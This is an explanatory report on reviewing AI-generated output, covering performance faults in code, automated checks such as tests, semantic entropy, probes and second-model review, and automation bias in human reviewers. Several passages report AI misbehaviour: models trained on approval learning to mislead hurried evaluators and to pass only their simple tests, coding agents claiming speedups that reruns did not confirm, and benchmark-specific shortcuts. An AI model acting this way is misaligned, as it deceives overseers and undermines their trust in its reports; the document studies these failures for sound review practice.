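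The researchers then read the code for 308 of the remaining tasks. In 99, the "faster" solution contained no real improvement, and in 15 of those it was identical to the ordinary one. In the other 209, it used a better method, but the test inputs were too small to show the benefit. For example, one task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three. The longest test list has six numbers, which makes 20 groups, while a list of 10,000 numbers has about 167 billion.

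Larger inputs revealed some of the hidden differences. Le and colleagues had language models write new tests, including one that replaced strings of at most ten characters with strings of a million. The better set of tests exposed 102 of the 209 improvements. It missed the rest partly because a large input helps only if it exercises the slow part of the code.

Small tests also hide the advantage of good code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions measurably beat the ordinary ones in 150 tasks with the original inputs, but they did so in as many as 698 with the new tests. Older claims that models write slow code may therefore be partly a result of the tests used.

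### Two faults in the order search

Suppose the shop's orders come from two older systems, so some appear twice. The model writes this function, and the page runs it on all the orders before every search:

```python
def remove_duplicates(orders):
    unique = []
    for order in orders:
        if order not in unique:
            unique.append(order)
    return unique
```

The function appears to contain one loop, but `order not in unique` is a second one, because Python compares the order with each of those already kept. If there are few duplicates, the function compares nearly every pair. For *n* orders, that makes

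n × (n − 1) / 2

comparisons, or about 500,000 for 1,000 orders and 5 × 10^11 for a million. At ten million comparisons a second, the first case takes 0.05 seconds and the second about 14 hours.

The repair is to record the orders already seen in a set, which Python can search almost directly however many items it holds:

```python
def remove_duplicates(orders):
    seen = set()
    unique = []
    for order in orders:
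        if order not in seen:
            seen.add(order)
            unique.append(order)
    return unique
```

Both versions return the same list, so a functional test on a few orders won't reveal the difference. An even better version would remove the duplicates once, when the shop imports the orders, and have the database return only the customer's own orders.

The other fault is in how the page looks up the delivery status of each order it has found:

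```python
def add_status(db, orders):
    result = []
    for order_id, product in orders:
        row = db.execute("SELECT status FROM deliveries WHERE order_id = ?",
                         (order_id,)).fetchone()
        result.append((product, row[0]))
    return result
```

The program sends one query to find the orders and then one more for each order, which developers call the n+1 query problem. At 2 milliseconds per query, a customer with 20 orders waits an extra 0.04 seconds and won't notice. A hotel chain with 2,000 orders waits an extra 4 seconds. According to *Querying Graph-Relational Data* (2025), the problem often goes unnoticed until a system holds a lot of data. It is even harder to notice on a developer's own computer, where queries don't cross a network.

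A single query can fetch the orders and their status together:

```python
query = ("SELECT orders.product, deliveries.status FROM orders "
         "LEFT JOIN deliveries ON deliveries.order_id = orders.id "
         "WHERE orders.customer_id = ? AND orders.product LIKE ?")
```

`LEFT JOIN` keeps orders that have no delivery record yet. A plain `JOIN` would drop them without an error, so this repair can introduce a functional fault.

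| Orders processed | Compare every pair | Look up each order in a set | Send one query per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005 seconds | 0.00001 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.05 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 100,000 | 8 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 14 hours | 0.1 seconds | 33 minutes |

The set column assumes that a lookup takes as long as a comparison. With 1,000 orders, the separate queries take 40 times as long as the comparisons, but with a million, the comparisons take 25 times as long as the queries. A reviewer who times the code only on a small sample could therefore fix the queries and leave the comparisons, which are the more serious fault at large volumes.

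### Simultaneous users, memory and time limits

A search page that seems merely slow to a reviewer testing it alone can fail when many people use it at once. Suppose the server has ten database connections and each search occupies one for 4 seconds. The server can then finish 2.5 searches a second. If customers start three a second, the queue grows by one every two seconds. After ten minutes, 300 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait another two minutes.

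Waiting times often rise faster than the number of users. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports a load test of a public-service application in which 95% of responses took less than 1.5 seconds with 100 simultaneous users, less than 15 seconds with 500 and less than 36 seconds with 1,000. The application runs a language model, which is much slower than a database search, but queues form in the same way in both.

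Memory use multiplies too. If an order takes up a kilobyte, a page that loads a million orders for each search needs about a gigabyte per search. Fifty simultaneous searches need about 50 gigabytes. If the server runs out of memory, it may crash for all customers, including those who aren't searching.

Missing time limits cause a similar failure. Suppose the page gets an order's status from a delivery company's system, and that system stops responding. Without a time limit, every search waits and keeps its connection, and after ten searches nobody else can use the page. A half-second limit lets the page show the order without its status.

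### How well models write fast code

In *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) compared models with experts on existing software. They collected 102 expert changes that had made three Python data libraries more efficient, and asked models to improve the original code. They measured time and memory at several input sizes and counted only differences larger than the measurement noise. The experts' changes sped up 93.1% of the tasks, by a factor of 15.5 on average, and lowered peak memory in 70.6%.

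Agents using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash usually kept the code correct, passing the functional tests in 84% to 94% of tasks. But they measurably changed the running time in only 14.7% to 17.6% of tasks, and peak memory in at most 2%. The comparison favours the experts, because every task comes from an improvement an expert had already found. The agents also couldn't see the performance tests.

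Newer agents do much better when they can measure their own progress. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 working programs, most of them scientific applications. It also gave them a test that reported the running time. Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, and 346 of those were at least 1.25 times as fast as the original. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least doubled the speed of 23 programs, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 17. The tasks and conditions differ too much from those in *SWE-Opt* to tell how much of the gain comes from better models.

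An agent told to make a program faster has speed as an explicit goal, whereas the shop asked only for a search page. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an ordinary request for new code. It had 13 models solve 99 short programming problems and 10 that need heavy computation. On average, other models' correct solutions took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on the short problems and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the heavy ones. These differences are modest compared with the difference between 0.1 seconds and 14 hours. But the benchmark fixes the amount of data for each problem, so it measures performance and provides little evidence about scalability.

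Complete applications may be worse. Rua and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, by two of the same researchers, that Android apps written by models contain ten times as many known performance faults for their size as apps written by people.

### Whether speed or function is the bigger problem

RAL-Bench is evidence that models often fail to write working applications, as well as neglecting qualities such as security and speed. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write complete applications modelled on 38 real projects. No model scored above 45% on the functional tests. Quality scores, which combine maintainability, security, robustness, efficiency and resource use, averaged about 50%. Pan and colleagues conclude that functional correctness is the main bottleneck.

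The scores don't separate function from quality as cleanly as this suggests. The efficiency score is

E = min(1, T_ref / T_gen)

where T_ref is the running time of the original project and T_gen that of the generated one. If the generated program fails any of the efficiency tests, *E* is zero, so a fast program with a functional fault scores the same as a program that never finishes. There are also only about 1.2 efficiency tests per project. And the scales differ, because an application that matched the original in every respect would score 100% on function but only 82% on quality, since the formula gives it half marks for maintainability.

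The models are also old (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are among the newest), and each had to write the whole application in one pass without running it. Later results from other kinds of task look different. In *Accelerate Bench*, 92% of the results were correct, and agents differed mainly in how much faster they made the programs. On Endor Labs' security leaderboard, the best agents' code usually worked, but more than half of the working solutions were insecure. Both sets of agents started from existing software and could run it, which is easier than writing an application from scratch.

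Functional failure was probably the most common problem when 2025 models wrote whole applications in one pass. It may not take reviewers the most effort, though, because ordinary tests catch many functional failures but don't catch the slow order page.

### From reading the code to a load test

The quickest check is to read the code and estimate how the work grows with the data. For each loop, the reviewer asks what determines its length, which might be the number of results on a page, one customer's orders or all the shop's orders. A loop over all the orders nested inside another such loop is a warning sign, as is a database query inside any loop. Some loops are hidden in short expressions such as `in` or `count` applied to a list. The reviewer also looks for code that loads a whole table and for calls to other systems without a time limit.

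The next check is to count the queries. In this test, `add_order` also saves a delivery record, and `search_orders` returns the status with each order.

```python
class CountingDatabase:
    def __init__(self, db):
        self.db = db
        self.queries = 0

    def execute(self, *args):
        self.queries += 1
        return self.db.execute(*args)

def count_queries(db):
    counter = CountingDatabase(db)
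    search_orders(counter, 1, "lamp")
    return counter.queries

def test_query_count_does_not_grow(db):
    add_order(db, customer_id=1, product="lamp")
    before = count_queries(db)
    for _ in range(999):
        add_order(db, customer_id=1, product="lamp")
    assert count_queries(db) == before
```

The version with one query per order sends two queries for one order and 1,001 for 1,000 orders, so it fails. The repaired version sends one query in both cases. Unlike a timing, the query count doesn't depend on the speed of the machine.

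Counting operations also catches faults that timing misses. In *ProcArena*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models database programs that were correct but slow, with faults such as running one query per row, and asked for faster versions. Most answers matched or beat the reference solution. But one answer from GPT-5.4 Mini took about as long as the reference while doing 516 times as many database operations, because the test tables were too small for the extra work to show in the timing. Such answers were rare, and five of the seven models did no more work than the reference on average.

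A single query can still make the database read a million rows, so the reviewer should also check the query plan, which describes how the database will find the data. For the order page, the plan should use an index on the customer number, so that the database can look up that customer's orders directly.

After that, the reviewer runs the program with increasing amounts of invented data, up to ten and a hundred times the expected volume, which should be in the written requirements. The extra margin covers forecasts that turn out too low. If *T₁* and *T₂* are the times for two amounts of data, the second ten times the first, the growth exponent is

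k = log₁₀(T₂ / T₁)

An exponent near 1 means the time grows in proportion to the data, and one near 2 means it grows with the square of the data. The pairwise comparison takes 0.05 seconds for 1,000 orders and 5 seconds for 10,000, so *k* = 2. The reviewer can stop there, before the 14-hour run, because the page already exceeds the shop's one-second limit. If the test machine can't hold a hundred times the expected volume, the reviewer can use the exponent to roughly estimate the running time.

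The invented data have to resemble the real data. A million orders spread over a million customers would never reveal the n+1 fault, because each customer would have only one order. The test needs a few customers like the hotel chain and many people searching at once. Each measurement also needs repeating, because in the PostgreSQL database that Zhang and colleagues used, the slowest of five runs of the same program typically took about twice as long as the fastest.

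The last step is to set limits in the tests and in the running program. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix to the scheduling software Cal.com. An agent replaced a nested loop and reported that the time had fallen from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The agent also added a test with up to 2,000 date ranges and a limit of 2 seconds, which a maintainer suggested lowering to 1. Even a 1-second limit would pass a version 14 times slower than the repaired one, but a much tighter limit could cause false alarms on a busy machine. In the running program, the limits are a maximum waiting time for each outside call and a maximum number of results per page.

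If the page breaks a limit, the repair request should specify which operation is slow and at what volume. *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025) found that a meaningful description of the problem was crucial to getting a useful improvement.

The reviewer then has to measure the new version, because an agent's claim that it is faster is weak evidence. Only 11% of the 1,262 performance fixes by agents that Qi and colleagues studied included a performance test. They reran 30 of the fixes that projects had accepted. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover, so the reviewer also needs to rerun the functional and security tests. Some of the new measurements should use data the agent hasn't seen, because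 *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that some large speedups came from shortcuts specific to the benchmark.

### When a simple solution is right

Many programs never handle much data. If a shop compares every pair of its 1,000 products once a night, the comparison takes 0.05 seconds. A developer who spends an hour removing that delay will need almost 200 years of nightly runs to save an hour of computer time. A script that someone runs once on a known file doesn't need a load test.

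Making code faster can also introduce faults. A common way to speed up a search is to keep a cache, a store of recent results. If the order page stores results under the search term alone, the second customer to search for "lamp" sees the first customer's orders. The cache can also show an order as undelivered after it has arrived.

The simple version is the better choice if the data has a maximum size, the program meets its time limit at that size, and a slow run would do no harm. A list of the shop's delivery countries has a maximum size, but the number of orders has no fixed limit. Text that strangers submit through a public form has none either, unless the program enforces one.

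## Using tests, detectors and second models to narrow the review

Programs can do part of a review. Some run tests, compare a model's repeated answers to the same question or read signals from inside the model. Others check claims against a source or have a second model read the output. All of them pass some faulty output and flag some correct output, so a reviewer needs to know which errors each one tends to miss.

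### What passing the tests proves

A computer can run a test suite of thousands of functional tests in minutes, but a pass proves nothing about inputs or requirements that no test covers.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with manual review. The non-profit, which evaluates AI models, had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to add to the project. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to repair. The sample is tiny, the model is old and both projects have unusually high standards.

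In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three other projects review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five models from 2024 and 2025. The patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench that people have checked by hand, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. Without knowing who had written what, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had once accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as 100%. On that scale, the models' test scores were still about 24 points higher than their acceptance scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

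METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after comments. Newer models may also do better. But a reviewer who accepted these patches because they passed the tests would have accepted many that the maintainers wanted changed.

The conclusions of a research paper are even harder to test automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, apart from one bug in the harness that the researchers fixed. They ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced their results. The people who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out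 of 6, both clear rejections.

One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found none of them useful and concluded that no useful signal existed. Rerunning its code would confirm that the experiments failed but wouldn't reveal that they were far too few to support the conclusion. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample, but neither decision was close. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when run on one of the questions.

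Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI points out that tests written for a particular change in a real project may be too strict for another valid solution. Suppose a test for the order page requires the message "Search is unavailable" and the page displays "Search is currently unavailable". The test fails, although the page does what the shop asked. When METR's maintainers read patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, they found valid ones for one of 27 problems. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to almost one in five.

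### Comparing repeated answers

A model that is guessing at a detail often gives a different one each time. A program can detect this by asking the same question several times in separate conversations, at a temperature above zero. It then groups the answers by meaning, because "1987" and "It opened in 1987" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

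H = −Σ p_k × ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose four of five answers say that a museum opened in 1987 and one says 1978. Then

H = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

If all five answers agree, the entropy H is zero, and if all five differ, it is ln 5, or about 1.61. The program flags answers whose entropy exceeds a threshold the team chooses. Pesaranghader and Li recommend asking about one fact at a time, because the entropy of a whole summary doesn't show which of its claims is unstable. They also warn that the temperature needs adjusting, since a high setting creates disagreement and a low one hides it. The method can be expensive, because asking about 60 claims ten times each takes 600 answers.

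The calculation can't reveal an error that appears in every sampled answer. If a model gives the same wrong year nine times out of ten, the chance that five answers all contain that year is 0.9^5, or about 59%, and in that case the entropy is zero. The method also raises false alarms on questions with several right answers, such as "Name a river in France". When the answers differ, somebody still has to find out which one, if any, is right.

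### The rephrasing test

Kim and colleagues vary the wording as well, to find out whether a model that has answered wrongly can produce the right answer at all. They start from a question with a known answer that the model got wrong. They then reword it without adding hints, and also vary the instructions and the sampling settings. The results place each error in one of three classes:

- It is a semantic illusion if at least one version of the question gets the right answer.
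- It is a confabulation if every version gets a wrong answer and none gets an expression of uncertainty.
- It is expressed uncertainty if no version gets the right answer and at least one gets a reply such as "I don't know".

The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

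Kim and colleagues used 30 rewordings and found that about ten were enough to give stable labels. With about ten, agreement with the labels from all 30 was about 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More rewordings can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, because the model may answer one of them correctly, but not the other way round. The measured share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit.

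They applied the test to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Allowing "I don't know" in the instructions cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. So in most cases where the models had confabulated, they could express doubt on at least one version of the question once the instructions allowed it.

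A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can't assign these labels, but can ask the question in ten ways and see whether the answers change. The most common answer may be wrong. For a typical semantic illusion, only 17% of Gemma's rewordings and 13% of Llama's got the right answer.

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. Seven of the detectors rely on some estimate of uncertainty. The table shows how many errors of each class they missed on average, under both ways of labelling.

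| Class of error | Missed (labels from answer-only instructions) | Missed (labels with "I don't know" also allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more readily than either kind of confident error. A detector can therefore score well overall by flagging answers on which the model tends to show doubt anyway, while missing more of the errors that a reader has no reason to question. The detectors missed half of the confabulations in the last column, which persisted even when the model could say "I don't know". Those confabulations made up only 4% of the errors, and the seven methods differed widely, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

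The classes also need different corrections. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but less than 4% of the confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside information corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. If ten rewordings of a question all get the same suspicious answer, an eleventh is unlikely to help, so it is better to give the model a relevant document or look the fact up.

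### Reading signals inside the model

A probe is a small program that estimates from a model's internal state whether its answer is wrong. To build a simple one, a developer collects questions with known answers and records the model's internal state *h*, a long list of numbers, for each. The developer then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the wrong answers and low for the right ones. The patterns for familiar and unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found are the kind of signal a probe can use. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe needs only one answer. Pesaranghader and Li cite research in which signals from the stage when a model processes the question indicated whether it would go on to make something up.

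In Kim and colleagues' comparison, methods that used the model's internal signals detected confabulations better than other uncertainty-based methods. Methods that relied on the confidence expressed in the text did worst, because a confabulation expresses no doubt.

People who use ChatGPT or Claude can't build a probe, because the providers don't give them access to the model's internal state. A team that runs its own model can build one, but has to train a new probe whenever it changes models, and a probe trained on trivia may fail on contracts. A probe may also fail to flag a popular misconception. If the training data repeats a false statement thousands of times, the model's internal state may look much as it does for a well-known fact.

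### Comparing claims with sources

A claim checker splits the output into single claims and searches a collection of documents for relevant passages. A model then judges whether the passages support each claim, contradict it or don't address it. In one of Pesaranghader and Li's examples, an answer gives the Bank of Canada's interest rate as 4.25%, and the checker finds 5.00% in the central bank's data and flags the answer. Because the evidence comes from outside the model that wrote the output, the checker can catch an error which that model repeats every time.

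The checker will pass a false claim if the document contains the same mistake or is out of date, or if the search finds a passage about something similar. It may flag a true claim that the collection doesn't cover. It has to check the reasoning as well as the final answer. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that correctly rejects a mortgage application but cites a limit of 0.7 when the guideline says 0.6. Checking only the decision would miss this error, which could lead to a wrong decision about the next applicant.

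Without a source, a checking model has to rely on what it learned in training. Xu and colleagues' main detector was right 89% of the time about whether an output contained a hallucination, but it often missed wrongly recalled facts. Half of the outputs in that test were faulty. Faulty outputs would be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the detector's flags would be false alarms.

### How many flags are right

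Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, 50 of which are false. A detector catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It therefore flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are right, and it misses ten false claims.

If *b* is the share of claims that are false, *s* the share of false claims that the detector catches and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then

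share of flags that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The same detector gives very different results when *b* changes.

| False claims in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |

Accuracy, the share of claims that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The detector is 89.5% accurate on the report with 50 false claims, but a program that never flagged anything would score 95%.

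The detector still saves work, because the reviewer checks 135 claims instead of 1,000. If they correct all 40 false claims among them, the share of false claims falls from 5% to 1%. That may be good enough for a newsletter, but ten undetected errors in a guide to drug doses could be dangerous. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that confident errors will be overrepresented among those ten. The reviewer should therefore check the claims that could do the most harm, whether or not the detector flags them.

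A team can estimate *s* and *f* by running the detector on claims that people have already checked. If the sample contains only 50 false claims, a measured catch rate of 80% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

Adding a second detector with the same rates may catch some of the ten false claims the first one missed. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent and the reviewer checks everything either one flags, they catch 48 of the 50 false claims but raise about 180 false alarms. If both miss the same claims, they still catch only 40.

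### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer can give a second model the request and the output and ask it to list any faults. The model can point out problems that no test covers, such as a missing requirement or a weak argument. But its comments are also language model output, so they may contain plausible errors.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tests whether AI reviewers raise the same points as human reviewers on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The AI reviewers raised only about 40% of the human reviewers' points. They often commented on other aspects of the code, so they may be more useful alongside a human reviewer than in place of one.

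An AI reviewer that comments on nearly every line may find more faults but bury them in useless remarks. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) therefore uses 584 pull requests, each with a known defect, to measure how often an AI reviewer identifies the defect and what share of its comments someone could act on. Both figures are useful when choosing such a tool. Three language models judge the comments, and they could make some of the same mistakes as the AI reviewers.

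The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the research. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Since both papers were poor, a program that rejected everything would have had the same record as the stricter reviewer, so the study can't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good paper.

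AI review is already common in software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. Of those with a recorded review, about 59% had comments only from agents and 10% only from people. Maintainers may have read other pull requests without leaving a comment.

### Whether two models make the same mistakes

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same developer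 shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

The same study used some models to judge other models' answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. If the three models' errors are equally large and average out to zero, averaging their forecasts cuts the squared error by about 15%, compared with 67% for independent errors. Forecasting may exaggerate the overlap, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but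 those figures come from other research.

The choice of model may matter more when reviewing a finished document. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a new conversation, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

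This evidence is tentative. Song worked alone, excluded one set of Claude's reviews after an audit raised doubts about its origin, and couldn't verify the others. Even the better pair missed 43% of the planted errors.

If a team uses a second model, the best choice on this evidence is a strong one from another developer. Its approval doesn't replace the other checks. The brief in *Flycatcher* had been through three rounds of AI review, according to its author.

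### Which aid to use for which failure

| Failure | Most useful aid | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Parser, compression and character checks | Read a few lines |
| Invented case, paper or package | Search in an independent database or index | Confirm that it is the right one and supports the claim |
| False detail that changes between answers | Reworded questions and semantic entropy | Find the right answer |
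| False detail that the model repeats every time | Comparison with a source, or a probe if the team runs the model | Judge whether the source is reliable and current |
| Summary that contradicts its document | Claim checker | Compare the flagged claims and the most harmful others with the document |
| Code that doesn't do what the request asked | Functional tests | Decide whether the code or the test is wrong |
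| Insecure code that works | Security tests and a scanner | Decide who may see and change what |
| Code that stalls under load | Query counts and load tests | Estimate the future volume |
| Requirement that nobody wrote down | Second model, asked what the request leaves out | Compare its list with how people will use the result |
| Conclusion that goes beyond the evidence | Second model, asked for its most serious objection | Get an expert's judgement |

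When one aid isn't enough, the next should use different evidence. If two models have approved the order page, asking a third will probably add less than signing in as one customer and trying to open another customer's order.

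## Why reviewers miss plausible errors

After tests, detectors and second models have checked the output, a person still has to accept or reject it, and people often accept wrong output. One reason is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by giving a customer the wrong refund deadline because the model supplied it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the program didn't flag, as when a developer accepts the leaking order page because the security scanner raised no alarm.

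### How a finished answer affects its reader

People who write clearly about a subject usually know something about it, so readers learn to treat good prose as a sign of competence. A model's prose is just as smooth when its output is a guess. Müller and colleagues cite research in which people took matching vocabulary as evidence that an answer was faithful, although a false answer can use the same words.

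Fluency probably makes people less critical, but there is little direct evidence for this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Attention also falls when a model is usually right. At the 0.8% rate of incorrect claims that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reviewer would check 125 claims, on average, to find one error. After a hundred checks that find nothing, it is hard to read the next claim as carefully as the first. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 synthesis of research from aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed over-reliance to where people direct their attention. People were most likely to skip a check when they had a lot else to think about. The effect of time pressure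 is less clear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, suggests that it depends on the task.

A finished answer can also anchor the reader's judgement. Someone who has just read that the notice period is two months tends to look for reasons that might be right, and may not think of other periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

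The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how well a real product works. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the results reflect both anchoring and misplaced trust.

### Two early experiments

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In this training, a program learns to predict which outputs people will approve, and the model learns to produce outputs that the program scores highly. If people approve some wrong answers, the model can improve its score by becoming more persuasive instead of more accurate.

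In one task, the model answered questions about a long passage and gave an argument for each answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. After training, the model was hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

In the other task, the model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one. People in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones. Its code also became more difficult to read. Evaluators accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often than before this training.

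Both models were small and the time limits were strict, so the experiment shows that training on approval from hurried reviewers can have this effect, but not how large it is in today's products.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 33 people had access to Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 worked without it. The group with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of five security-related tasks. When asked to add a student's name and age to a database, 36% of this group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. Yet on every task, the assisted group rated its own code as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs.

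Within the assisted group, participants who trusted the assistant most tended to have the least secure code. One participant tested that the assistant's message-signing program worked and submitted it, although it was insecure. About 85% of the participants were students. Across all tasks combined, the difference in security between the assisted and unassisted groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

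### What newer experiments found

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this comparison with 44 professional developers. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. On the harder task, Copilot raised the share of working programs from 45% to 91%. But none of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the researchers had told the developers that security would be assessed.

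Few of the 44 developers realised that their code was insecure. Only eight said so after working without Copilot, and three after working with it. The study therefore found overconfidence about security again, this time with a newer model and professional programmers. It doesn't confirm that the assistant causes the overconfidence, because the difference between eight and three could be due to chance.

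People also struggle to judge very short pieces of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line that checks whether a function's result is acceptable, and half of these were wrong. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

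Suppose 10 of 100 assertions are wrong and a programmer reviews them at these rates. The programmer accepts about 67 correct assertions and 5 incorrect ones, so 7% of the accepted assertions are still wrong. The programmer also rejects the other 23 correct assertions, which somebody then has to investigate.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points.

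Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

That trial compares flawed advice with sound advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, did include unaided decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI advice lowered the professionals' accuracy significantly below their unaided level, while correct advice raised it a great deal.

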